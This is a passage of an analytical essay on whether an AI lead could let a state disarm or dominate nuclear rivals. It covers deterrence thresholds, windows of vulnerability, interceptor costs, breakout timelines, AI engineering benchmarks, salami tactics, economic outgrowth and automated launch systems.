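Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI knew the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with 100 per cent certainty. She doubted that he would just accept it. Most presidents probably wouldn't, but the lack of a reliable estimate protects the victim only if the attacker knows its estimate is unreliable. Governments have often started conventional wars with far too much confidence, as Russia did in Ukraine in 2022. If an AI had been right about everything its owners could check, they might be dangerously willing to believe its claim to have found every weapon, which they couldn't check.

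### How much damage have leaders accepted?

D stands for the harm a government expects, and there is no agreed level of harm that a government will refuse to bear. Winter-Levy says that level would depend on the stakes, the leaders and their psychology, and that nobody could define it in advance.

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, thought by the end of his term that the United States could deter a Soviet attack if it was able to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. His analysts had chosen these figures partly because warheads beyond that point added little destruction, so they are weak evidence of what Soviet leaders would have tolerated.

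Leaders' actions in a crisis are better evidence. In October 1962, President Kennedy considered bombing the Soviet missiles in Cuba. McNamara's notes of a meeting on 21 October record that the Americans had probably found no more than 60 per cent of the missiles on the island. General Maxwell Taylor said the best he could offer was to destroy 90 per cent of those. By those figures, an air strike would have destroyed only about 54 per cent of the total. Kennedy went ahead with a naval blockade instead.

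He had other reasons, including the risk of a wider war, so the case doesn't show what figure would have persuaded him. But the president did ask about missiles nobody had found, which an estimate covering only known targets would have left out.

Kennedy was willing to take risks. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, he later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would have ended in war at between one in three and even. A leader may be more willing to let danger build gradually, while the other side can still back down, than to create it with a single irreversible order. The threshold formula treats these risks as equivalent, so it may exaggerate how ready leaders would be to attack.

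### The nuclear taboo

States seem reluctant to use nuclear weapons partly for reasons other than fear of retaliation. The United States didn't use them in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union didn't use them in Afghanistan, although neither enemy could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of this restraint to a nuclear taboo, a widely shared belief that using these weapons is wrong in itself. Winter-Levy says that American leaders during the nuclear monopoly didn't think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

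The public may be less of an obstacle than those leaders believed. In a survey published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran. About 60 per cent said they would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it avoided an invasion in which 20,000 American soldiers were expected to die. These answers don't suggest that a firm taboo would hold back a frightened government, though people may react differently to a real attack.

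More accurate weapons could weaken the taboo further by making an attack less destructive. The distance at which an explosion's blast can destroy a given target grows roughly with the cube root of the explosion's power. If a missile lands half as far from its target, it can destroy it with a warhead one-eighth as powerful. If it lands a tenth as far away, it needs only a thousandth of the power, so a warhead of about half a kiloton could replace one of 500 kilotons. An explosion that small would kill far fewer people nearby, and if its fireball didn't touch the ground, it would also produce much less local fallout.

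This might satisfy a leader whose main objection was to killing millions of people, but not one who believed that any nuclear use would make the next one easier. An attacker could avoid breaking the taboo by using drones, conventional missiles or cyberattacks, if AI made them good enough.

An attacker using smaller warheads also needs better information about where the targets are. A warhead with a thousandth of the explosive power covers about a hundredth of the area, so an attacker trying to hit a moving truck would need about a hundred times as many to cover the same ground. An attack that killed few enough people to avoid moral objections would therefore work only if the attacker knew almost exactly where every target was. A less certain attacker would have to choose between killing more people and leaving more weapons intact.

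### More than one nuclear rival

The calculation so far has been for an attacker with one rival. Payne (2022), in *Multilateral Deterrence*, discusses the newer situation where the United States, Russia and China all deter one another. If the United States led in AI and wanted to escape retaliation, it would have to disarm Russia, China and North Korea. With a 90 per cent chance of disarming each, and independent results, its chance of disarming all three would be only 73 per cent. If retaliation by any one of them did the same damage, the value of winning would have to exceed about 38, compared with 12.2 for a single rival.

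The United States might also run short of warheads. Aiming two at each of China's 475 or so intercontinental launchers and Russia's 324 long-range land-based missiles would take 1,598 warheads, even if every mobile launcher were parked in a known place. American missiles carry about 1,370 deployed warheads. The government could load more from storage, but that would take time and its rivals might notice. This is another reason for a leader to want conventional or cyber methods that don't use up the country's nuclear arsenal.

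Attacking the rivals one at a time would require fewer weapons at once but would lose the advantage of surprise. Missiles flying from American silos to China would also pass over Russia, whose officers would have only minutes to decide whether Russia was the target. Firing from submarines could avoid that route.

If the first attack succeeded, the remaining rivals, especially a small state such as North Korea, might give in to American demands. But they would also know that a disarming strike was possible, and they could send out their missile trucks and submarines within hours.

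## Could a lagging state repair its deterrent in time?

Sending missile trucks out of their garrisons takes hours, but most other repairs to a deterrent take months or years. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the outcome depends on how fast AI progress turns into a usable military advantage and how fast the threatened state adapts. If the threat arrives first, the state faces a window of vulnerability until its countermeasures are in place.

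A window could open even if AI progress were fairly steady, because a government might be slow to respond for bureaucratic or political reasons. The Soviet navy, for example, took years to adapt to American submarine tracking.

### How long would a window stay open?

Suppose the leader can use a new method F months after it starts work. Its rival notices the danger after N months and needs another R months to fix it. The window then lasts

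N + R − F

months, and there is no window if this is zero or less. The numbers in the table are invented, but they show how different kinds of threat compare.

| Threat | Leader is ready (F) | Rival notices (N) | Repair takes (R) | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptors in orbit, built at an ordinary pace | 60 | 12 | 36 | None |
| The same interceptors, built much faster | 24 | 6 | 36 | 18 months |
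| Better analysis of data already held | 6 | 30 | 3 | 27 months |
| The same analysis, but the rival starts repairs at once on suspicion | 6 | 0 | 3 | None |

A rival gets warning of large construction projects. Nobody could launch thousands of interceptors or fill an ocean with sensors in secret, so the rival could start responding while the leader was still building.

Software gives much less warning. Winter-Levy points out that if AI suddenly let the United States draw much better conclusions from the images and signals it already collects, other states might not know. In the third row of the table, the repair is quick, since it might just mean netting and new patrol routes, but the window is the longest because the rival doesn't know it has anything to repair.

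Other states can also see hardware launch without knowing its purpose. Pimpale gives the example of an orbital nuclear bombardment system, which would violate the Outer Space Treaty, disguised as a space data centre. He also says that Starlink, SpaceX's communications satellite network, could be secretly turned into a radar system for constant surveillance.

A state can close a period of vulnerability it can't detect only by making repairs before it has proof that it needs them, and some of that money will go on threats that never appear. Glaser's case for keeping several kinds of nuclear force partly addresses this problem. If a state has missiles on submarines, on trucks and in silos, it can discover late that one of these forces is exposed and still rely on the others.

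An attacker would need all these forces to be vulnerable at once, and Soviet submarines and silos seem never to have been vulnerable to the United States at the same time. If three kinds of force were each vulnerable for one year in five, at unrelated times, all three would be vulnerable together less than 1 per cent of the time. A large AI lead would make this overlap far more likely, because the same tools might make trucks, submarines and command networks vulnerable within months of each other.

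### What would each side have to spend?

Repairs don't last if the leader can undo each one for less than it cost. The ratio between these two costs, called the cost-exchange ratio, has long favoured the side that retaliates. In Pimpale's illustration, AI cuts the price of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000, while the missile it has to stop still costs $1 million. The ratio would go from ten to one against missile defence to ten to one in its favour.

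Pimpale argues that this would also change how arms races end. In earlier races both sides bore similar costs, and they agreed to limits when the costs became too great. A state whose costs kept falling would have less reason to stop.

Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, without any progress in robotics; the hundredfold fall is only an illustration. His figures for Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace allow a rough check of this forecast. The two companies spend 49 to 69 per cent of their money on research and overheads, and the rest on production. The table shows how far production costs would have to fall if research and overheads cost nothing.

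| Overall cut in cost | Fall needed in production costs |
|---|---|
| Two- to threefold | None |
| Tenfold | 68 to 80 per cent |
| Hundredfold | 97 to 98 per cent |

Rocket production includes a good deal of office work, such as test engineering, as well as welding and assembly. A tenfold cut in cost therefore seems possible, though it would require automating much of production as well as design. A hundredfold cut would require nearly everything that goes into a rocket, including materials, to become almost free.

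Pimpale's detailed estimate for ground-based interceptors is easier to believe than the illustration. He expects the price to fall from about $70 million to about $3 million. He thinks a company like SpaceX could already build one for a quarter of today's price, about $17.5 million, so AI would have to provide only a further sixfold cut. But each interceptor also sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials, and AI would do little to reduce that. With one silo each, the total per interceptor would fall only from $91 million to $24 million. Pimpale proposes grouping the interceptors. If ten could share a $21 million site, each would cost about $5 million, including its share of the site.

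The cost ratio also depends on how many interceptors the leader needs for each missile. If a missile released one warhead and ten convincing balloons, four shots at each object would take 44 interceptors. At $100,000 each, those would cost $4.4 million, again more than the $1 million missile. Defending from orbit takes far more interceptors, because the leader needs about 1,600 to have one within reach of a single launch. That comes to $160 million for every extra missile in a salvo from one area. The leader would do better against missiles launched at different times, but against a salvo, the interceptors would cost more than the missiles even if their price fell a hundredfold.

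Silos would be easier for the leader to counter. If American prices are any guide, a lagging state would pay about $21 million for each new silo, not counting the missile. The leader could aim two accurate warheads at it, and if AI cut the price of a missile to a few million dollars, destroying silos might cost less than building them. A lagging state would therefore get more from repairs that are already cheap, such as decoys and recorded submarine noise, because even a very advanced rival would struggle to counter those for less than they cost.

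### Pimpale's estimate of two to five years

Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to break out, meaning to gain the ability to disarm its rivals. His scenario is set between 2032 and 2038. Two years looks optimistic, because he separately allows three to five years for building the missile defences that he thinks make the scheme viable. To finish in two years, the leading state would have to start building them before it had the lead, or attack without a complete defence.

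Better design can't save all of this time. Pimpale appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a job gets faster. If AI does a share a of the work s times as fast, the speed of the whole job rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Suppose a weapons programme takes ten years, with six for design and software and four for manufacturing and physical tests. If AI did the design and software work ten times as fast, the programme would take 4.6 years. Even if AI did that work instantly, the programme would still take four years.

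Launching the hardware would add to the delay. Pimpale assumes that an orbital interceptor weighs about a tonne, so putting 100,000 of them in orbit would take about 1,000 launches of a rocket that could lift 100 tonnes, or almost one launch a day for three years. Satellites in such low orbits last only about five years, so if construction took five years, the first interceptors would be falling out of orbit by the time the last ones were launched.

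The breakout time is also much longer than the current American lead over China, which Pimpale puts at seven months. If the lead stayed at seven months, then seven months into the American project China would have AI as good as the United States had at the start, and the project would still have 17 to 53 months to run. So the estimate applies only if the lead is much longer than today's or keeps growing. Pimpale thinks it could grow, partly because laboratories would leak less if governments treated their methods as military secrets.

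### How much does AI speed up engineering in 2026?

Pimpale's figures on AI capability are already out of date. Earlier this year he wrote that AI could handle one-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability, and he expected it to handle tasks of several days in the early 2030s. The one-hour figure came from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. Task length here means the time a human expert would need.

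Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of four hours at 80 per cent reliability in early 2026. METR's latest results, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), use a new set of longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year. On this measure, AI has already reached the level that Pimpale expected it to reach in the early 2030s.

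But METR's time horizons mostly cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. AI does much worse on ordinary work. Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a task their models can complete 80 per cent of the time on real work inside each company, and gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. Weapons engineering is probably closer to this kind of work than to a benchmark.

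There is also evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes an 11-week investigation in which METR had access to Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the company's use of its own AI, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence for this from the public version of the report. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, cited by Naam, think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

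A doubling is far less than the tenfold speed-up in research that Aschenbrenner's argument relies on. The doubling is also for AI research, where experiments run on computers, whereas weapons research sometimes requires physical tests.

AI is less advanced in hardware design, but Pimpale's description of it as poor at physical reasoning is now too pessimistic. *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (Zou, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on computer-aided design, in which engineers make precise digital models of parts. All 12 designs it made from written descriptions met the listed requirements, and 11 passed checks for geometric validity. The complex designs took a little over an hour and a half on average.

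The model did much worse when parts had to fit together. When the researchers gave it engineering drawings for three sets of parts, one set fitted together, another had parts that overlapped, and the third had missing structures and wrong dimensions. In a separate test, the model had to rebuild 11 existing designs so that engineers could edit them. Only four of the rebuilt designs were valid and still worked after all ten changes the researchers tried.

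These failures are serious because an interceptor contains many parts that have to fit together, and engineers revise them constantly. Zou and colleagues think professionals still need to check the model's work. But Pimpale's scenario begins in 2032, and at the current rate of improvement these faults probably won't last until then. Manufacturing and flight tests seem more likely to determine how long an interceptor takes to develop.

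### Does a deterrent only buy time?

The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* accepts that the leader would probably be too uncertain to attack at first, but argues that this only postpones the problem. Deterrence survived earlier threats from new weapons partly because the weapons arrived slowly enough for rivals to respond. The essay gives the hypothetical example of a United States with fully developed intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. AI could produce a similar gap by packing decades of military research into a few years.

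The essay argues that a lagging state would use the leading state's uncertainty to improve its retaliatory forces, which would prolong the uncertainty and give it more time. This can continue until technological progress slows, but only if the lagging state improves its forces fast enough. Without comparable AI it can't, and it eventually loses.

On this argument, a state's AI industry matters more than the size of its arsenal. The essay predicts that China will keep its deterrent, because it can use its own AI to automate industry and design new weapons. Russia has about seven times as many warheads as China but can barely compete in AI, so the essay predicts that its forces and economy will become obsolete. The smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm. Part of the argument about Russia is that it might collapse politically, as the Soviet Union did, which wouldn't require anyone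 to defeat its nuclear weapons.

The best argument that a lagging state could repair its deterrent in time is that many repairs don't need advanced technology. Pimpale estimates that a defender could cover remote roads with metal mesh and opaque fabric in weeks or months, which would hide missile trucks from radar and cameras. But the leader could then build satellites that detect exhaust gases leaking from the covered roads. The defender would have to seal and ventilate these tunnels or switch to electric trucks. Each round costs more, and confining the trucks to special tunnels removes their main advantage, which is that they can use ordinary roads. Cheap countermeasures might therefore work for years, but not indefinitely.

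The leader would also face delays. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that governments rarely adopt technology as fast as it appears, because they have to test it, rewrite military doctrine and change their bureaucracies. The second stage of Golden Dome, for example, isn't due until ten years after Trump ordered the system. AI could speed up the design and paperwork, but a government that would face nuclear retaliation if anything went wrong has an unusually good reason to test thoroughly. If testing and rehearsal took 18 months, the 27-month window in the earlier example would shrink to nine months.

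Such delays give a rival time to expand its arsenal. The essay points out that even if Golden Dome took only the three years the Trump administration estimated, a rival would have plenty of time to add warheads. The Pentagon's figures imply that China added about 400 between 2020 and 2024, without the pressure of an AI emergency. Bureaucracy can slow the lagging state too, but that state only has to keep the leader uncertain.

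A state with no AI industry could also use other people's models. Pimpale assumes that Russia would rely on open models several years behind the best. Open models are now only about four months behind, so this assumption is much too pessimistic. If the gap stayed that small, Russian engineers would have most of the help that American engineers had four months earlier.

It might not continue, because the Chinese developers of the strongest open models could stop releasing them. Running AI on the scale of a national weapons programme also takes many chips, which Russia can't make. China could supply both the models and the chips, as the essay acknowledges, and it would have a motive, because a United States able to disarm Russia would have one less rival to worry about in an attack on China. A four-month gap would matter much more if progress sped up. If AI capability doubled every month, the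 leader would be 16 times ahead.

The claim that deterrents only buy time is therefore convincing for a state that lacks access to advanced AI and faces a leader whose advantage keeps growing. It is much weaker for China and any state China is willing to help.

### Slow progress, a long lead and a takeoff within months

The time available for repairs depends on how AI develops. In the table, the lead is the time before the leader's rival has equally good AI. Multiplying the lead by the pace of research gives how much ordinary progress the leader could make in that time. The leads and paces are illustrative.

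| Case | Lead | Pace of research | Ordinary progress made | Time to build anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 7 months | 2 times normal | 14 months | 7 months |
| Lead of several years | 3 years | 10 times normal | 30 years | 3 years |
| Takeoff within months | 3 months | 100 times normal | 25 years | 3 months |

If progress is slow, a major nuclear power should be able to keep up. Fourteen months of ordinary progress is shorter than the current delay to America's new ground-based interceptor. A window of vulnerability could still open if a government neglected its forces, but the leading state would have trouble exploiting it before it closed.

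Pimpale's argument best fits a lead of several years, because the leader would have the knowledge to design new weapons and the time to build them. Its rival would notice the construction and could spend those years hiding, dispersing and multiplying its forces. Russia might manage this for some time because its arsenal is large and varied, but North Korea would have much less room for error.

In a fast takeoff, AI would go from below human ability to far above it in weeks or months. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are least confident about this case. The leader would make almost as much scientific progress as in the previous case but have only three months to turn it into hardware. It would have to rely on existing weapons and on software for analysing intelligence or attacking command networks. A rival is least likely to notice these threats.

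The leader would also have to trust its nuclear strategy to a system only weeks old. Winter-Levy expects political and institutional obstacles to outlast the technical ones, though he says nobody can know for how long. If the leader hesitated for three months, a rival with its own AI industry would go through its own takeoff and could start repairing any weaknesses it found in its deterrent.

A rival without an AI industry wouldn't catch up after three months, so a fast takeoff would give the leader several years to build satellites and interceptors. In the first few months, the rival could do little more than send out its missile trucks and submarines, and its safety would depend mainly on the forces it had already built. This is one reason Lalwani wants governments to take a fast takeoff seriously even if they think it unlikely, and to start checking their nuclear systems now for weaknesses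 that advanced AI could exploit.

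## Could an AI leader dominate a nuclear rival without disarming it?

An AI leader that doubted it could disarm Russia or China might leave their nuclear weapons alone and try to get its way through better conventional forces, a larger economy, cyberattacks or propaganda. It would have to avoid doing anything its rival would fight a nuclear war to stop. The value of this subnuclear dominance depends on how much the rival can protect by threatening nuclear war.

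### What is worth a nuclear war?

Others will believe a government that threatens to use nuclear weapons when it faces conquest, but few would believe the same threat over a fishing ground, because carrying it out would harm the government far more than losing the fish would.

Nuclear powers can therefore still fight over smaller disputes. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* explains this with the stability-instability paradox. Nuclear weapons may prevent nuclear war but make smaller conflicts more likely, because both sides think the fighting can't escalate too far.

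India and Pakistan are the usual example of the paradox. In April 2025 an attack in Indian-administered Kashmir killed 27 people, most of them tourists. The crisis that followed involved air strikes, missiles, drones and cyberattacks, according to the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta*. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire in May. The Modern War Institute's *The Logics of Military Force* uses the paradox to explain why neither used nuclear weapons, but if both governments had been sure the fighting couldn't escalate, they would have had less reason to stop so soon. The Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* finds that their leaders have handled crises since 1999 with more nuclear restraint than people usually recognise, although India has become keener to show that it can hurt Pakistan.

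*Nuclear Opportunism and Strategic Ceiling* argues more broadly that the wars of 2025 lowered the threshold for intense conventional fighting, while nuclear arsenals still limited escalation. Only one side had nuclear weapons in its other two examples, Israel's war with Iran and Russia's war in Ukraine, so they are better evidence of what can happen to states without a deterrent.

### One slice at a time

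A state can sometimes take something valuable from a nuclear power piece by piece. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the name of this method to Mátyás Rákosi, a Hungarian Communist leader of the 1940s, who boasted of slicing up his opponents like a salami. Each slice is a fait accompli, a change that one side makes without the other's consent, so the other side must accept it or start the fight itself. China has expanded its control of the South China Sea through patrols and construction, and Russia has gradually moved border fences inside Georgia.

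States often gain territory this way. *Salami Tactics* cites research by the political scientist Dan Altman, who found that since the First World War states have gained territory by fait accompli about nine times as often as by threats. Altman's *Evolution of Territorial Conquest after 1945* adds that challengers now more often seize a small region and then try to avoid war.

The formula for critical risk helps explain why this works. Suppose a state values its position in a region at 100 and nuclear war at −100. It would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of nuclear war rather than lose the whole region at once. If a rival takes the region in ten equal pieces, each is worth only 10, and the state would accept at most a 9 per cent chance of war to save one. It could therefore lose all ten pieces without ever accepting more than a 9 per cent chance of war for any one of them.

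The answer changes if the state expects the first loss to lead to the others.

| Chance that giving up one piece means losing all ten | Highest chance of nuclear war the state will accept |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 100% | 50% |

*Salami Tactics* therefore lists a low fear of further losses among five conditions that favour this approach. The other four are that retaliation would bring heavy losses, the change is hard to reverse, making it takes little effort, and it opens the way to further gains. An AI leader might meet most of these conditions. Its drones could occupy a reef, and its robots could fortify it before anyone decided how to respond. Experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed also worried that AI would make war politically easier, and a government that risks no soldiers may be more willing to attempt such a seizure. But a rival that can see the leader's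 advantage growing has good reason to expect more seizures, so it may resist the first one harder.

### Taiwan

Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize or defend what he calls marginal territory, even against a nuclear power. He cites drones as a recent example of what early adopters can gain, since they helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine slow Russia's advance.

Taiwan is the most important case, and the effect of an AI lead there would depend on who had it. If China led, it might use AI at the start of an invasion to find and hit American ships and bases in the western Pacific, which Fearon notes are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. An American president who had lost the conventional battle could threaten nuclear war, but China might not believe that the president would risk American cities for a distant island. The threat would be much more credible if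 China went on to attack the United States itself.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Taiwan is central to the production of AI chips, so if the factories survived the war, China would gain them along with the territory and could use them to extend its lead. That gives the United States a stronger reason to fight for Taiwan than for most distant territory.

If the United States led in AI, it might be able to sink a Chinese fleet invading Taiwan without attacking the Chinese mainland. China would lose the war but none of the territory it already held, and a nuclear strike would be hard to justify. Chinese nuclear threats would become more believable if American attacks spread to the mainland, or if defeat seemed likely to bring down the government. Even complete success would leave the United States defending Taiwan as it does now, which is far short of dominating China.

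Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders once several states have it, because attackers have to expose themselves to cross ground. An invasion fleet crossing the Taiwan Strait would be even more exposed. This is somewhat reassuring for Taiwan if China's AI is only slightly better than America's, but less so if the gap is large.

### Outgrowing every rival

A country can also become more powerful without taking anything from others. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the industrial revolution, when industrialising economies grew faster than the rest. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether this could happen again on a much larger scale, until one country produced over 99 per cent of the world's output.

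People limit economic growth today, because a country can't quickly make more workers. With AI and robots it could, and the extra workers would produce the means to make still more. In Forethought's simplest model, an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, so its output after t years is

Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is its starting output and k sets the speed. Suppose one economy is twice the size of another, and they begin by growing at 4 and 2 per cent a year. After 20 years the larger one is six times as big, and after 24 years it is 26 times as big. (The formula gives it infinite output after 25 years, so real growth would have to slow down before then.)

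Countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy, which makes it harder for one to leave the others behind. Forethought estimates that a country would need more than half of world output to do this alone, and the United States has about a quarter. But Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and if American output grew eightfold while everyone else's stayed the same, America's share would rise to about 73 per cent.

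The more serious objection is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies could make the most money by selling their AI abroad, and the new robots would be built and studied there too. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world only if it tried hard to stop its technology from spreading. The United States and its allies would most likely do this by extending their export controls on AI chips.

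A comment on the forum version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, goes further, arguing that once AI does all the research, there will be no human researchers to leak secrets or spy for rivals, so even a small country with a head start could outgrow everyone else. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, argues that no technological advantage lasts long because rivals copy it or invent something better. Experience so far supports Bracken, since Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones, but people still do much of the research, so the comment's scenario hasn't been tested.

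It is hard to imagine a government starting a nuclear war because its neighbour's economy was growing too fast. The rival's nuclear threat would become believable only if the leader used its wealth to do something else, such as impose a blockade that threatened famine. Forethought deliberately leaves out military intervention, and the comment assumes that nobody attacks the leader or imposes a severe trade embargo.

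Fearon doubts that such wealth would give the leader much power over nuclear states, since even North Korea is safe from invasion. But great powers want more than safety from invasion. A Russia or China with 1 per cent of world output might keep its borders and government while losing its allies, its export markets and any say in the use of space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest could become far richer than everyone else combined. Its rivals might not think any single asteroid or orbiting solar plant was worth a war.

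Outgrowing a rival could be the first step towards disarming it, because a state with a hundredth of the leader's output would struggle to keep replacing the submarines, tunnels and decoys that its deterrent depends on.

### Sanctions and cyberattacks

A rich AI leader could try to use its wealth to coerce a nuclear rival. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that states' record of coercing nuclear-armed opponents with sanctions, cyberattacks and information operations was "extremely mixed, to put it very generously". The best-known cases support this judgement. The United Nations has imposed sanctions on North Korea since its first nuclear test, but the country has kept expanding its arsenal. Western sanctions after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 didn't make Russia leave, or stop it from invading the rest of Ukraine eight years later.

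These sanctions were weaker than those an AI leader might impose. Russia could sell its oil to China and India, and North Korea trades with China. If one country produced nearly everything, its targets would have no one else to trade with. But a government that puts its own survival first can ask its people to endure a lot of hardship, and it would lose its best protection if it gave up its nuclear weapons to end the sanctions.

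Cyberattacks could do harm much faster. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI-enabled weapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. Weeks without electricity, clean water or working supply chains might kill many people. The country's government could then credibly threaten nuclear retaliation, just as it could after heavy bombing.

The leader would therefore do better to keep the damage small and its own role unclear. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that covert attacks undermine deterrence by punishment, since the victim may not know whom to punish. But secrecy also makes coercion harder, because a victim can't give in unless it knows who is attacking and what they want. A series of anonymous power cuts might weaken a rival, but it wouldn't make the rival withdraw from an island.

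### Persuasion and subversion

Mueller also lists information control among the powers that some people expect from advanced AI, including tools that could "effectively manipulate and reprogram adversary political systems". A state with such tools wouldn't need to worry about retaliation, even though its rival's submarines and missiles would all still work, because leaders who agreed with it wouldn't order any.

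Fearon thinks it is fanciful that AI could quickly persuade a large majority of people to accept whatever its owner wanted. He expects AI propaganda to make people more divided and less willing to trust anyone, as social media already has in democracies. Individuals and small groups would have these tools too, so the leading state would be only one of many voices.

Division within a rival country could still help the AI leader. Fearon says distrust makes it harder for a society to act together, and a country that can't agree on a budget may be slow to repair its deterrent. Division would probably hurt the United States more than North Korea, where the government controls what people can read. An AI leader might have more success influencing a few officials than a whole population, by bribing or blackmailing them, or by giving them very good advice that also served the leader's interests.

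Nuclear threats are of little use against any of this. A government might threaten war if it caught a rival organising a coup, but it can't identify the moment when foreign influence becomes too much. Even if it could, some of its own members might disagree.

Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani all expect nuclear weapons to keep protecting the interests that states care about most. They are probably right about losses that a government can recognise in time, such as an invasion, a blockade or the collapse of the power grid. Their argument is weaker for slow losses, because a government has to decide that it is losing something vital while it still has the means and the will to resist. Outgrowing a rival seems a more realistic danger than subverting it, because it requires only fast growth and tight control of technology, not a power of persuasion that nobody has shown to exist.

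### Would automated threats be easier to believe?

A state could try to protect smaller interests by making its nuclear threats depend less on a human decision. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that an automated launch system would make threats more credible, because a computer would launch even if doing so were suicidal. Strategists compare this to a driver in a game of chicken throwing the steering wheel out of the window so that he can't swerve.

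They tested the idea on people in Britain, who read about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if the alliance used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision to launch, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detected such an attack. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

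Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked, and said whether they would support British participation in the attack.

| Sample | Effect of automation on expected chance of nuclear use | Effect on willingness to attack |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Up 12.3 percentage points | Lower; strong opposition rose from 10.9% to 20% |
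| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No statistically significant change |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant change; about 39% either way | Down about 9 percentage points |

The second experiment used milder wording that no longer said a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The politicians also read this wording, but because there were so few of them, each saw both versions of the threat, in random order.

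Each experiment gave the idea some support. Members of the public consistently found the automated threat more credible. The politicians didn't, but they became less willing to attack. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that, with a computer in charge, the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates or thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The result for politicians comes from a small sample, and people who see both versions can sometimes guess what the researchers are looking for. A survey also can't reproduce the pressure of a real crisis or the doubt about whether Russia had switched the system on.

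Members of the public also thought automation would make an accidental launch more likely, by 13 points in the first experiment. This might discourage a state from building such a system, but it could also make the threat more frightening.

In the experiment, the aggressor uses automation to keep what it has taken. An AI leader could likewise seize territory with its superior army, then use automation to deter anyone from taking it back. Schwartz and Horowitz warn in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that states may find this tempting despite the danger.

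Automation might help a weaker state even more, since a stronger one can often win without nuclear threats. A state that expected to lose any conventional war could announce that its missiles would launch automatically if foreign troops crossed a certain line. The Soviet Union built the partly automated Perimeter system with Cold War technology, so such a system wouldn't need advanced AI.

But an automated retaliation system needs a clear trigger. It can detect aircraft or explosions, but it can't easily identify the point at which a trade dispute becomes economic strangulation or a foreign power has too much influence over parliament. Automation would therefore help least against gradual methods, where nuclear threats are already hard to believe. A state with a large AI lead might also be able to hack the system, leaving the weaker state with neither human control nor a reliable deterrent.

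### Countries without nuclear weapons

All of this concerns the nine states that have nuclear weapons. An AI leader with a vastly superior army could invade most of the other 180-plus states without fearing nuclear retaliation from its victim. It would still face other problems, such as guerrilla resistance, lost trade and the hostility of other governments.

Some of these countries rely on a nuclear ally. The United States has promised to defend Japan, South Korea and the members of NATO, a policy called extended deterrence. Such promises are harder to believe than a threat to defend one's own territory, because the ally has to risk its own cities for somebody else's. In the first British experiment, between 42 and 47 per cent of participants supported attacking Russian forces in Estonia, a NATO ally, even at the risk of a nuclear strike.

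An ally can make its promise to defend a country more convincing by stationing troops there. These troops, known as a tripwire, may be too few to stop an invasion, but an invader would have to kill some of them, and the ally would then find it hard to stay out of the war. Britain leads a NATO tripwire force in Estonia. Altman (2018) thinks tripwires are often the best way to deter a fait accompli and gives West Berlin as a precedent. But he warns that sending them can provoke the other side, and that troops from smaller allies may not be enough. A tripwire also does not protect against cyberattacks or economic pressure.

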